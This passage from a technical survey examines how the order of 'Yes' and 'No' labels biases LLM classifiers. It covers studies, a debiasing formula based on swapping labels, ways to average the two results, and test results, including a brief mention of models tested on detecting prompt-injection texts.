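The same thing can happen with two labels. Suppose half the messages in a collection are threats, and the model has a pull toward the first label. With invented figures:

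| Order | Threats classified correctly | Harmless messages classified correctly | Accuracy | Messages labeled as threats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes-first | 90% | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| No-first | 70% | 90% | 80% | 40% |

Accuracy is the same in both orders, but the number of reported threats is 50% higher in yes-first order. Someone estimating how common threats are would get two very different answers from classifiers that look equally good. To detect the bias, the user has to compare the share of "yes" answers in the two orders, or the errors on each class.

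Label order can vary unnoticed within an evaluation. In *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024) asked models for the probability that a film review was positive or negative. The prompt for Claude 2 listed the labels as "positive or negative", and the prompt for Claude 3 listed them as "negative or positive". On about 25,000 reviews, Claude 2 was right 93.5% of the time and Claude 3 94.2%. A large effect of label order on accuracy is therefore unlikely, unless the difference between the models hid it. But these figures can't show whether either model leaned toward one label, because the model and the order changed together.

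### Is the direction a stable trait of a model?

The position a model favours can change with how the question is asked. The clearest evidence is GPT-5-mini, which favoured the last option (recency) in the yes/no format and the first (primacy) in open restatement, even though the moral accounts were the same.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were more consistent in Huang's tests. Both favoured the last option with both words and letters, so the direction of the bias can stay the same across formats even when its size changes.

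The format alone doesn't determine which position a model favors either. As a group, GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 favored the first of two labeled options, while GPT-5-mini favored the second of two lettered verdicts. The studies differ in both the age of the models and the type of task, so we can't tell from them which difference accounts for the reversal.

In prompts that print "yes" and "no", all the sizable effects in Huang's two studies favor the last label. A classifier with this bias would report too few positives when "yes" comes first and too many when "no" does. A bias toward the last label is a sensible first guess for a recent model, but the evidence comes from moral questions, and several models showed almost no effect. Running a sample of texts in both orders and comparing the shares of "yes" would show the direction for a particular classifier.

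## Which texts change class when the order changes, and why?

Reversing the label order doesn't change the class of most texts, as in Huang and Zhang's study of everyday actions. The texts that change are mostly those that were already hard to classify.

### Less evidence, more order effect

In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) varied the difficulty of the questions. They gave five models, all now old, questions with two possible answers, then asked each question again with the answers swapped. The models were three small open ones (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Phi-4 14B) and Google's Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.

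The questions came from SQuAD-it, an Italian translation of a reading-comprehension dataset. Labruna and colleagues made three versions of the same 7,609 questions:

- **Low uncertainty:** the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and offered the correct answer and a plausible wrong one.
- **Medium uncertainty:** the question and the answers were the same, but there was no passage.
- **High uncertainty:** there was no passage, and both answers were wrong and unrelated to the question.

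They also used two collections of human judgments. WebGPT has 14,346 pairs of answers to open-ended questions. People rated one answer in each pair higher than the other. Winning Arguments has 807 pairs of similar replies from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. One reply in each pair had persuaded the original poster, and the model had to pick that reply without seeing the original post.

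These are the percentages of correct choices, with the correct answer printed first and then with it printed second:

| Model | Low | Medium | High | WebGPT | Winning Arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 / 84.6 | 66.2 / 28.8 | 64.8 / 10.8 | 83.7 / 37.2 | 41.1 / 75.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 91.8 / 90.7 | 69.5 / 66.2 | 41.1 / 59.0 | 73.6 / 56.3 | 30.2 / 82.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92.3 / 91.2 | 63.7 / 76.1 | 70.5 / 28.8 | 78.8 / 50.5 | 17.8 / 82.0 |
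| Gemini 1.5 | 93.0 / 90.9 | 76.5 / 61.2 | 61.6 / 26.2 | 79.1 / 49.0 | 32.1 / 80.8 |
| Gemini 2 | 93.0 / 91.3 | 69.3 / 76.2 | 25.6 / 52.2 | 64.9 / 69.6 | 47.0 / 76.6 |

The two orders differed by 3 points on average when the prompt included the passage, 15 points when it didn't, and 35 points when the two answers were irrelevant. Labruna and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but the three levels of difficulty have no numerical scale, so they can't show whether it is.

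In the high-uncertainty version neither answer is correct, so "correct" is just a name for one of the two irrelevant answers. The scores there show how often each model picked an option by its place. Llama picked the first option about 65% of the time and the second about 10%. The remaining quarter of its replies were invalid, meaning that they didn't follow the required format. (The published figures fit together if invalid replies count as errors.)

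Invalid replies were common in this version. Gemini 2 produced about 1,700 in each order, while no model produced more than 37 when the passage was present. The prompt told the models to choose an answer even if both seemed wrong, but many replies evidently did not follow this instruction. Labruna and colleagues suggest adding a third option, such as "neither response is valid", in future tests.

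Invalid replies also inflate Llama's accuracy gap in the medium version. Llama gave 507 invalid replies when the correct answer came first and 2,026 when it came second. Without them, its accuracy would still differ greatly, at about 71% and 39%.

Harder questions made the order effect larger, but its direction differed between models. In the medium version, Phi-4 and Gemini 2 did better when the correct answer came second. Labruna and colleagues suggest that these models may have relied less on position and more on reasoning. That explanation seems unlikely, because a model that ignored position would score about the same in both orders.

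On the Winning Arguments dataset, every model did better with the persuasive reply second, by 30 to 64 points. Labruna and colleagues guess, but did not test, that models treat the second reply as a rebuttal or refinement of the first, as later posts in online discussions often are. The models were also close to guessing on this task, with accuracy of 50% to 62% averaged over the two orders, so the content of the replies did little to offset the effect of position.

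The options in all these tests were answers, not the words "yes" and "no", and the models replied with a letter. In the SQuAD-it prompts, A was always on the first line, so a preference for the letter A would look like a preference for the first position. The effect sizes in the table are therefore a poor guide to yes/no prompts. The link between weak evidence and a large order effect is more likely to hold for them, because it doesn't depend on what the options are.

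### Why the same bias flips a close call and not a clear one

Huang fitted a formula to the moral dilemmas that accounts for this link. The first step was to measure each model's stance on each dilemma, written θ, by having the model rate the action and its alternative on numerical scales. No yes/no answer was involved. A θ of +1 means that the model is fully in favor of the action and −1 that it is fully against. The probability of an answer in favor is then

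p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

The function σ converts log-odds into a probability. The number m is the model's susceptibility to one feature of the prompt, such as the order of the labels. It has a plus sign when that feature makes the answer in favor more likely and a minus sign when it makes that answer less likely. The number s is the width of the transition, so the smaller s is, the more abruptly the answer switches from one side to the other as θ passes zero.

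The same formula can describe a yes/no classifier, with θ as the strength of the evidence that a message is a threat. Reversing the labels then changes the log-odds by 2m/s for every message, however clear it is. But the change in probability varies a lot. Suppose m is 0.1 and s is 0.2, so that reversing the labels moves the log-odds by 1:

| Message | θ | p(yes), order that helps "yes" | p(yes), order that helps "no" | Change |
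| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubtful | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Fairly clear threat | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Obvious threat | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

Only the doubtful message changes class. With a cutoff of 0.5, a message flips when θ lies between −m and m, because θ + m is then positive and θ − m is negative. The width s does not affect which messages flip, but it changes how far their probabilities move. If s were 0.03, the doubtful message would go from 0.99 to 0.16, while the fairly clear one would stay above 0.99 in both orders.

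A test set of easy texts can therefore hide the bias. On a thousand obvious threats, reversing the labels would change this classifier's average p(yes) by 2 percentage points without changing the class of any message. On a thousand messages like the doubtful one, the average would change by 24 points and every message would change class. Huang likewise says of the dilemmas that a set of questions on which the model strongly favors one answer would show almost no bias, however susceptible the model is.

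So a near-zero average can mean several things, and Huang's data contain three examples:

- **GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning** was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a bias had plenty of room to appear. The fitted m was only −0.03. The 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.09, though, which leaves room for a moderate bias.
- **Gemini 3 Flash** was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. The fit attributes its flat average to two opposing pulls, a strong one toward the word "no" and a weaker one toward the first option.
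- **Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning** had such a narrow transition (s was 0.03) that the data couldn't pin down its susceptibility.

Only the first of these is good evidence of robustness.

The formula works better for averages than for individual texts. Huang used it to predict Haiku 4.5's biases on the ten new dilemmas before decoding the yes/no answers. It predicted a position term of −0.37. The observed term was −0.32, and the average from the original dilemmas was closer to that than the prediction was. The predictions for single dilemmas correlated only weakly with the results, at 0.39 for position and 0.20 for the answer word. One likely reason is that the formula uses the same m for every text, but some texts may be more susceptible to the bias than others.

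### Close calls in ordinary benchmarks

In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) found the same pattern in multiple-choice tests with 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. They rotated the options so that each one appeared once in every position, and counted a question as a flip if the content of the model's choice changed.

For a given model and benchmark, answers flipped more often when the two leading options had similar probabilities in the original order. The median AUC was 0.85, meaning that the gap between those probabilities was smaller for a randomly chosen question that flipped than for one that didn't about 85% of the time.

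Flips were also rarer in more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since a question that flips must have received at least one wrong answer. But closeness still predicted flips among questions that the model got wrong in every order, so low accuracy doesn't fully explain them. Ok and colleagues don't claim that uncertainty causes the flips, and their check on closeness covered only questions with three or more options.

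With two labels, the gap is the distance of the log-odds from zero. A small gap in one order isn't enough for a flip, because the original order must also favor the winning label more than the new order does. Suppose that changing from yes-first to no-first lowers the log-odds by 1. A message at +0.3 drops to −0.7 and changes class, but a message at −0.3 drops to −1.3 and keeps its class.

### A flip can hide a real preference

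Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, tested whether flips are only harmless tie-breaking by a model that has no preference but must choose. They had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B choose between wall colors for a child's room, and between job applicants' résumés. The options in each comparison were similar in quality.

Yin and colleagues found that models had weak preferences between colors, but position overrode them when randomness was set to zero. At each of four levels of quality, a model picked the same position at least 98% of the time. Yin and colleagues then raised the randomness and repeated both orders many times. In eight of the 12 combinations of model and quality level, one color won significantly more often than the other over the two orders combined.

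In Huang's formula, θ was small but not zero, so a text that flips may still contain usable evidence about its class. A single answer in one order doesn't show that evidence.

Each model also tended to favor the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, although the models switched at different levels of quality. GPT-4o-mini, for example, favored the first color in the two best groups and the second color in the two worst. The implications for "yes" and "no" are unclear, since they don't differ in quality in the same way.

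### How order enters the computation

A model can react to order only if some part of its computation depends on that order. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, identify two such parts in the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They are causal attention, which passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and position encoding, which supplies information about tokens' positions. The remaining components process a token the same way wherever it is.

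Wang, Zhang and colleagues offer a hypothesis to explain which position gains. They gave Llama 3 8B a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document around. They then repeated the test with attention between the documents blocked. The comparison suggested that causal attention tends to favor distant content, near the start of the prompt, while the most common form of position encoding tends to favor nearby content. If so, the net effect could favor either position. The finding may not apply to the labels in "Yes or No", however, because the test used long documents and the labels are only one word apart.

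Wang, Zhang and colleagues next removed both sources of order dependence without retraining the model. Their method, PINE, lets the documents attend to each other in both directions. It also assigns the documents new positions, placing those that matter most to a token closest to it, as measured by attention scores computed without position encoding. They prove that the output is then the same for every order of the documents.

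They tested PINE on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a model picks the better of two responses. These are some of the scores on its reasoning questions, in percent:

| Model | Better response first | Better response second | Average of the two | PINE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | 42.8 | 62.3 | 52.6 | 61.0 |
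| Qwen 1.5 72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 69.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 86.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 91.3 |

The larger models tended to favor the first response and the smallest ones the second.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that PINE improved accuracy on these questions by 8 to 10 points in most cases over a run with shuffled responses. But a shuffled run should score close to the average of the two fixed orders, and several scored well below it. Llama 3 8B got 65.3% when shuffled, lower than its score in either order, and PINE gives it almost no gain over the average. Four of the other models in the table still gain between 3 and 9 points over their averages, while Qwen 1.5 72B loses 7. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen 1.5 72B was poorly trained.

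PINE removes the order effect by changing the model's attention and position encoding, which confirms that the effect operates through them. Because PINE changes both, the result doesn't show how much each contributes. The method requires access to the model's internals, and with two responses it took about twice as long as normal processing.

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) moved the passage in a multiple-choice prompt. Across 21 open models with causal attention, accuracy averaged 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came last. When the passage comes last, the model processes the options before it reaches the passage, so its representations of the options can't reflect the passage's content.

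When Ok and Lee blocked attention from the options to the passage in the better arrangement, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. When they copied the options' internal representations from the better arrangement into the worse one, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 60.5%. Printing the options a second time after the passage raised it to 62.8%. Blocking attention lowered accuracy more than moving the passage did, so part of the drop from blocking may come from disrupting the model in a way that never occurred in training.

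These experiments show that causal attention can cause a large order effect, but the effect comes from whether the passage or the options come first, not from which option comes first. For a yes/no classifier, the results are a good reason to put the text before the labels.

To study the preference for early items, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained several models from scratch to recall lists of 64 items in any order. GPT-2, a small Llama model and an older kind of network tended to begin with the first items. All three are autoregressive, meaning they process text in one direction. A T5 model, which reads the list in both directions, was about equally likely to start anywhere. This fits the idea that one-way processing favors early items, but T5 also differs from the other models in other ways.

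Their evidence about training is stronger because they changed the task but kept the models the same. When the task was to recall only the last few items, the models became better at recalling items near the end. Training on both tasks together gave the GPT-2 models an advantage at both ends of the list. What a model has to retrieve during training can therefore create either kind of bias, at least for long lists.

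Salvatore and colleagues also disrupted attention sinks, the unusually strong attention that many models direct at the first token of a sequence. This removed the advantage of early items but had little effect on recall of recent ones. In the example prompt about a threat, the first token comes long before either label, so it isn't clear why an attention sink would favor the label printed first.

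The direction of the bias is hardest to explain. A model's attention rule and position encoding stay the same across prompts, yet Phi-4 favored the first answer on WebGPT and the second on Winning Arguments. Training must therefore influence which position the model favors in a given task. The proposed reasons for particular directions, such as the habit of rebutting earlier posts online, are still inferences from behavior. None of these experiments identifies a specific mechanism behind a preference between a printed "yes" and a printed "no".

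## How does swapping the labels work, and what does it cancel?

A label swap gives each label a turn in each position, so a pull toward one position helps "yes" once and "no" once. The full version uses two prompts for every text:

1. Write the question in the positive, put the text before it, and make two versions of the last line, "Answer Yes or No" and "Answer No or Yes". Change nothing else.
2. Send the two prompts as separate requests. In a single conversation, the model would see its first answer when giving the second.
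3. Translate each answer into the class it stands for in its own prompt.
4. Combine the two answers. If the service supplies token probabilities, average the log-odds of the affirmative class. If it supplies only words, accept the class when the answers agree and flag the text when they don't.
5. Keep the original answers, and report the share of "yes" in each order next to the combined result.

Translating the answers is trivial when the prompt prints only the words, because "Yes" means a threat in both versions, but letters are easier to get wrong. Suppose A stands for "yes" in one prompt and for "no" in the other. A model that finds a threat both times answers A and then B, which looks like a disagreement, while a model that always picks the first option answers A twice, which looks like agreement. Pooling the letters before translating them therefore makes the biased model look more reliable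 than the good one. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a method for combining the verdicts of people and models that compare two responses, defines a separate translation rule for each order and applies it before calculating anything.

*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) gives an example of why the separate results for each label assignment are worth keeping. Kang gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, pairs of survey questions in both orders and measured the difference between the orders in how often its two answers disagreed. The answer options were lettered A and B, and Kang ran each item with both assignments of the letters. For one pair of questions from a 1997 survey, the difference was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other. The average is +0.18, which is far from both results. In four of the 13 lettered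 items, the model passed Kang's test with one assignment and failed it with the other.

### Three operations that people call a swap

Exchanging the printed words is only one of the changes that go by this name. The other two are exchanging what the letters stand for and reversing the question's polarity. They cancel different things when the user averages the two results:

| Operation | First prompt | Second prompt | Cancels | Leaves |
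| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange the printed words | "Yes or No" | "No or Yes" | Position bias | Word and verdict preferences |
| Exchange what the letters stand for | "A. Yes, B. No" | "A. No, B. Yes" | Position bias and letter preference | Word and verdict preferences |
| Reverse the question, keep the order | "Does this message contain a threat?" | "Is this message free of threats?" | Position bias, word preference and verdict preference | Any mismatch between the two questions |

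Exchanging what the letters stand for cancels both the bias toward a position and the bias toward a letter, but the user can't tell how much each contributed. Moving whole lines, so that "B. No" comes above "A. Yes", would cancel only the position bias. It would have helped little with the Llama 2 classifier that kept choosing "(B)" wherever it appeared.

Polarity reversal can cancel a bias toward either option's position as well as a bias toward affirming or denying. In the first prompt, the answer that means "threat" is "yes", which is the first option and the affirmative verdict. In the second, it is "no", which is the last option and the negative verdict. Each bias therefore favors the threat class in one prompt and disfavors it in the other. The biases cancel only if the model treats the two questions as exact opposites and each bias is equally strong in both prompts. These conditions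 are hard to meet because the questions are worded differently.

Reversing the question and the answer order together, with only two prompts, cancels none of the position bias. For example, if "Does this message contain a threat? Yes or No" is paired with "Is this message free of threats? No or Yes", the answer that means "threat" comes first both times. Using both questions in both orders, which takes four prompts, avoids the problem.

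### Why the average cancels the bias

Let c be the log-odds of "yes" that the model would give a text if position had no influence. Let b be the amount that the first position adds to whichever label occupies it. A model that favors the last position has a negative b. Then

log-odds in yes-first order = c + b

log-odds in no-first order = c − b

Half the sum of the two is c, and half the difference is b. The user doesn't need to know the size or direction of the bias in advance.

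If c = 0.4 and b = 1, the log-odds of "yes" are 1.4 when "yes" comes first and −0.6 when "no" comes first. The probabilities of "yes" are then 0.80 and 0.35, so the two prompts give opposite answers. The mean log-odds is 0.4, which converts to a probability of 0.60, so the corrected class is "yes".

This correction requires both label orders. Log-odds of 1.4 in yes-first order could come from a text with c = 1.4 and no position bias, or from one with c = −0.6 and a bias of 2, and those two texts belong to opposite classes. Zhang, Meng and colleagues prove more generally that, for models that compare two responses, two orders are necessary and sufficient to separate the preference from the position bias.

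According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), position bias is easier to isolate than most other biases because a user can show a model the same pair in both orders. A bias tied to a feature of the item itself is harder to isolate. If a model finds threats more readily in long messages, for example, the user can't tell from its score for one long message how much comes from the length. The user would need two versions of the message that differ only in length.

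Besides the judgment of the text, c contains every other influence that stays the same when the labels are swapped, including a preference for the word "yes".

### Averaging log-odds or averaging probabilities

Many users would simply average the two probabilities. In the example this gives 0.58, close to the 0.60 from the log-odds. The gap grows with the bias:

| c | b | p(yes), yes-first | p(yes), no-first | From mean log-odds | Plain mean |
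| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.63 |

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which presents another method for correcting models that compare responses, proves that the plain mean always lies closer to 0.5 than the corrected value, unless b or c is zero. This is because the same change in log-odds moves a probability less near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. In the last row, position adds 3 to the log-odds in one order and subtracts 3 in the other. From 0.88, the probability can rise by at most 0.12, but it can fall much further.

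With a cutoff of 0.5, the plain mean and the mean log-odds give the same label. The plain mean exceeds 0.5, and the mean log-odds is positive, exactly when the probability of "yes" in one order is greater than the probability of "no" in the other. When the two answers conflict, both averages therefore give the more confident one. In the worked example, the result is "yes" because 0.80 for "yes" is higher than 0.65 for "no".

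This guarantee does not extend beyond two prompts. If a user adds a third prompt and gets probabilities of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.04, the mean probability is 0.51, a narrow "yes", but the mean log-odds is −0.33, a "no".

At other cutoffs, the two averages can lead to different decisions even with two prompts. A forum that hides messages only above 0.8 would hide the message in the last row if it averaged log-odds, but not if it averaged probabilities. The two methods can also rank texts differently. Averaging log-odds puts the message in the last row above the one in the first row, while averaging probabilities puts it below. If b were the same for every text, the rankings would be identical, because the mean probability would always increase with c.

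The case for averaging log-odds assumes that position adds a fixed amount to them. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models revise their beliefs as evidence arrives, assumes that position adds a fixed amount to the probability itself. If so, averaging the two probabilities cancels the bias exactly, but averaging their log-odds doesn't. A single pair of answers, such as 0.80 and 0.35, can't show which assumption is right because it fits both.

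Across many texts, a fixed shift in log-odds looks more plausible than a fixed shift in probability. A fixed shift in probability would move clear texts as much as doubtful ones, whereas the order effects in Huang's dilemmas and in ordinary benchmarks were concentrated in close calls. It could also push probabilities above 1, since adding 0.2 to 0.95 gives 1.15. In *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe open software for reading decisions from a model's token probabilities. They average log-probabilities because this cancels the bias exactly if each position adds a fixed amount to the logit of whichever option occupies it. For two labels, averaging log-probabilities is the same as averaging log-odds.

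One extreme value can dominate the mean of the log-odds. If the model gives 0.9999 in one order and 0.10 in the other, the mean log-odds corresponds to a probability of 0.97, while the plain mean is 0.55. Both favor "yes", but 0.97 is a lot of confidence for two answers that conflict. Extreme probabilities are common in some models. For 17 of Kang's 18 pairs of questions, more than half of the probabilities were above 0.99 or below 0.01. A reported probability of exactly zero, like the one in Willison's pelican example, has no finite log-odds. Limiting the probabilities to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999 before converting them avoids the infinity, but the choice of range is arbitrary and can affect the result.

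The plain mean is how often a service would return "yes" for the text if it printed the labels in random order and drew each answer according to the model's probabilities. It is the wrong number for estimating the model's output without the position bias.

### When the bias doesn't cancel

The derivation needs b to be equal and opposite in the two orders for each text, but b can differ between texts. If b is 0.2 for one message and 2 for another, averaging the log-odds from the two orders recovers c for both. This is an advantage over measuring the bias on a sample of texts and subtracting the same number from the log-odds of the rest.

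The correction fails when position shifts the log-odds by different amounts in the two orders. Suppose c is 0.4 again, but position adds 1 in yes-first order and subtracts 2 in no-first order. The log-odds are then 1.4 and −1.6, with a mean of −0.1. The corrected probability is 0.475, so the text gets the wrong class. In general, if position adds b₁ in one order and subtracts b₂ in the other, the mean differs from c by (b₁ − b₂)/2.

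The user cannot tell from the two answers whether the assumption holds. Log-odds of 1.4 and −1.6 fit a text with c = −0.1 and a symmetric position bias of 1.5, but they fit equally well a text with c = 0.4, the same position bias, and a preference of 0.5 for the word "no". The formula returns values for c and b in either case, because any two numbers have a mean and a half-difference.

The order of the labels can also change how the model reads the text, which is a harder problem. If printing "No" first makes a model give more weight to innocent explanations, the effect will be large for messages that have one and absent for those that don't, so there is no single c to recover. The mean is still a reasonable compromise between the two readings, but it isn't the judgment of an unbiased model. The résumé and wall-color experiments by Yin and colleagues give some reason to worry about this,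 since the position a model favored depended on how good the options were.

Longer lists of options make it possible to test the assumption that position only adds a fixed amount. Zhang, Yang and colleagues rotate the list so that each option takes every position once, then average the results. If the assumption held, reversing the original list would no longer change any answer, but in their tests with 20 options it still changed some. One possible reason is that rotation keeps most options next to the same neighbors, and the model processes each option in light of the ones before it.

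With two labels, the flip rate after the correction is useless as a test, because it would be zero even if every corrected answer were wrong. The only two orders are "Yes or No" and "No or Yes", and the swap already uses both, so starting from the reversed prompt gives the same average.

### Both orders, or one order at random

Asking about every text twice doubles the number of prompts. Another version of the swap asks once per text, with the labels in a random order each time. Camuffo and colleagues recommend randomizing the order of options as standard practice when models label documents, and reporting a check on whether the order matters.

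In a hypothetical set of 1,000 messages, the model outputs "yes" for 300 and "no" for 500, regardless of the order of the labels. For the other 200, it outputs whichever label comes first.

| Design | "Yes" | "No" | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes-first for all | 500 | 500 | – |
| No-first for all | 300 | 700 | – |
| One random order per message | About 400 | About 600 | – |
| Both orders for every message | 300 | 500 | 200 |

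The random design gives a total near 40%, halfway between the two fixed orders. Chance usually changes this total by less than 1.5 percentage points, but it determines the labels of 200 individual messages. Someone who wants to know whether a particular message is a threat can't tell whether its label came from the model's reading of the message or from the random order.

Those 200 labels are right about half the time, whatever the messages contain. If only 20 of the 200 messages are threats, random order mislabels about 100 messages. Printing "No" first every time would mislabel only 20, and printing "Yes" first would mislabel 180. A fixed order can therefore be more accurate, but random order doesn't require the user to know which fixed order is better.

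The user can still measure the bias with a random order. About half the messages get each order, and the share of "yes" would be around 50% in one half and 30% in the other. The 20-point gap would have a margin of error of about six points either way. From this, the user can estimate that roughly a fifth of the messages follow the label order, but can't tell which ones.

When a model compares responses, the order effect can be recovered without showing any pair twice. Cai and colleagues show that if a model compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, the three results constrain one another, and a suitable mix of orders separates the position bias from the preferences. A yes/no classifier's answer about one message doesn't constrain its answer about the next, so separating c from b for a given message requires a second query about that message.

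Choosing the order at random for each text can also give one order to more than half the texts. A formula from Ok and colleagues splits a model's overall option bias into two factors. It held exactly when every option appeared in every position equally often, but was off by a median of about one sixth when they drew four random orderings per question. The user of a yes/no classifier can avoid an unequal split by shuffling the texts and assigning each order to exactly half of them. To compare two collections, the user should do this separately within each one.

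Even if random label order splits the doubtful messages evenly between yes and no, some comparisons will still be unfair. In the earlier example, two forums have 200 clear threats each, but one has 500 doubtful messages and the other has 50. With random order, the classifier would report about 450 threats in the first forum and 225 in the second. The first would look twice as threatening, although the whole difference comes from messages whose classification depends on the order of the labels.

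### A randomized mapping in use

There was good reason to randomize in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, a September 2026 paper about services that hide the model's probabilities but let the user add a number to a token's logit before the model picks an answer. If the user subtracts 1.39 from the logit of the affirmative token, the model picks that token only when its original probability was at least 0.8. Each such query gives one bit of information, which is whether the hidden probability is above or below the chosen cutoff.

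The aim was to check and adjust a model's probabilities with at most one query per question, as in ordinary use, so no question could be asked in both orders. Instead, each question used either "A. True, B. False" or "A. False, B. True", chosen by coin flip. The questions were 3,270 true-or-false items from BoolQ, a reading-comprehension dataset, and 56,168 pairs of a question and a candidate answer from MMLU, an exam benchmark.

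The researchers could read the probabilities of their four open models directly, so they also measured the effect that the coin flip was meant to guard against. Swapping the letters' meanings changed the probability of the same answer by an average of 19.7 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 5.6 points in Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma had the smallest shift and Mistral the largest. The paper gives one figure per model and doesn't separate BoolQ from MMLU. The figures are absolute changes, so they don't show which letter or line gained probability.

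The random mapping prevents a bias toward A, or toward the first line, from systematically favoring "true", but it doesn't remove the bias from individual probabilities. With the opposite mapping, a Mistral score would have been about 23 points higher or lower on average. The paper's measurements of each model therefore include this random variation. A classifier that averaged the two mappings might be better or worse calibrated than the one the paper measured.

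### What to do with a text that flips

When both orders give only words, the user has to decide what to do with the 200 flagged messages. Assume for simplicity that the other 800 labels are correct. The true share of threats is then somewhere between 30% and 50%, and the rule for flagged messages determines the figure that the user reports:

| Rule | Reported share of "yes" | When it is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
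| Treat as a tie and count each as half | 40% | Half of the flagged messages are threats |
| Abstain and leave them out | 37.5% (300 of 800) | Threats are as common among flagged messages as among the rest |
| Have people review them | Depends on what they find | The reviewers are right |

The 40% figure, which random order also produces, is therefore based on a guess that half of the flagged messages are threats. The true share is 32% if 20 of them are threats and 48% if 180 are. Position bias gives no reason to expect an even split, because the answer flips when the model is nearly undecided, and a model can be nearly undecided about harmless sarcasm every time.

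Review is the only one of these rules that brings in new information. Reviewers don't need to read all 200 messages just to estimate the share of threats. If they read a random 50 and found five threats, the user would estimate 20 among the 200. For decisions about individual messages, someone has to read each one or accept a default, such as leaving a flagged message up.

A classifier can use token probabilities to label flagged messages without a reviewer, because the mean log-odds is rarely exactly zero. It may still be wise to send a person the messages whose mean is closest to zero.

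The rule for ties can also change the conclusion of an experiment. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and grouped their votes in fours, two in each order. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero produced more two-to-two ties in Qwen3.6-27B. The estimated effect on accuracy differed by 9.84 percentage points depending on whether they counted ties as abstentions or settled them with a fair coin. A coin flip is right for half of ties on average, so this difference corresponds to a rise of nearly 20 percentage points in the share of ties.

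Greater consistency can lead to more ties. In the worked example, with c = 0.4 and b = 1, the model says "yes" with probability 0.80 in one order and 0.35 in the other. Suppose "yes" is correct. If the user collects two random answers in each order, "yes" wins the vote 42% of the time, "no" wins 17%, and 42% are ties. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it says "yes" twice in one order and "no" twice in the other. Every vote is then a tie, even though the model's probabilities still favor "yes" overall. If the classifier abstains on ties, accuracy falls from 42% to zero. If a coin flip decides them, it falls from 62% to 50%.

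A tie doesn't prove that a message is ambiguous either, because the position bias may be strong enough to override a moderately clear case. Zhang, Meng and colleagues prove that forced choices between two answers are compatible with any share of true ties short of 100%, so such data can't show how many texts fit neither label. They let both people and models answer "tie", and a yes/no prompt could likewise offer "Unclear" as a third label. If "Unclear" stays last while "Yes" and "No" trade places, the position bias between those two still cancels, but any bias toward the last option will inflate the number of texts labeled unclear.

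## How well does the swap work when it is tested?

Zhang, Yang and colleagues, who wrote the AnyJev software, ran the closest test on a yes/no question. They had eleven open models decide whether each of 300 texts was a prompt injection, an instruction planted in a text to hijack a model that reads it. They excluded three models from the results because those models put too much probability on replies other than the two labels.

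Their swap isn't the usual one. AnyJev always prints "Yes" on the first line and "No" on the second, and exchanges the descriptions beside them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues don't print the prompt for this task, but with invented wording the options in the first version would look like this:

```
Yes. The text is an injection attempt.
No. The text is not an injection attempt.
```

and in the second like this:

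```
Yes. The text is not an injection attempt.
No. The text is an injection attempt.
```

Averaging the results from the two versions cancels both the position bias and a preference for the word "yes", because "Yes" and the first line both stand for the opposite class in the second version. But this use of "Yes" is odd, and a model may follow the word's usual meaning and ignore the description given in the prompt.

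There is some evidence that models do this. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), an audit of demographic bias in decision models, cites an experiment by Sun and colleagues, who replaced the labels 0 and 1 with "no" and "yes" while keeping the descriptions the same. This changed 70.4% of the answers in one open model. It also lowered the chance that Jev would rank a random positive case above a random negative one from 0.81 to 0.58, where 0.50 is guessing. Some of the flips in the injection test may therefore come from models following the word rather than from position bias.

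These are the results for the eight remaining models:

| Model | Answers that flip | Accuracy, listed order | Accuracy, both orders combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 20.3% | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 42.7% | 70.7% | 79.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.3% | 69.7% | 70.7% |
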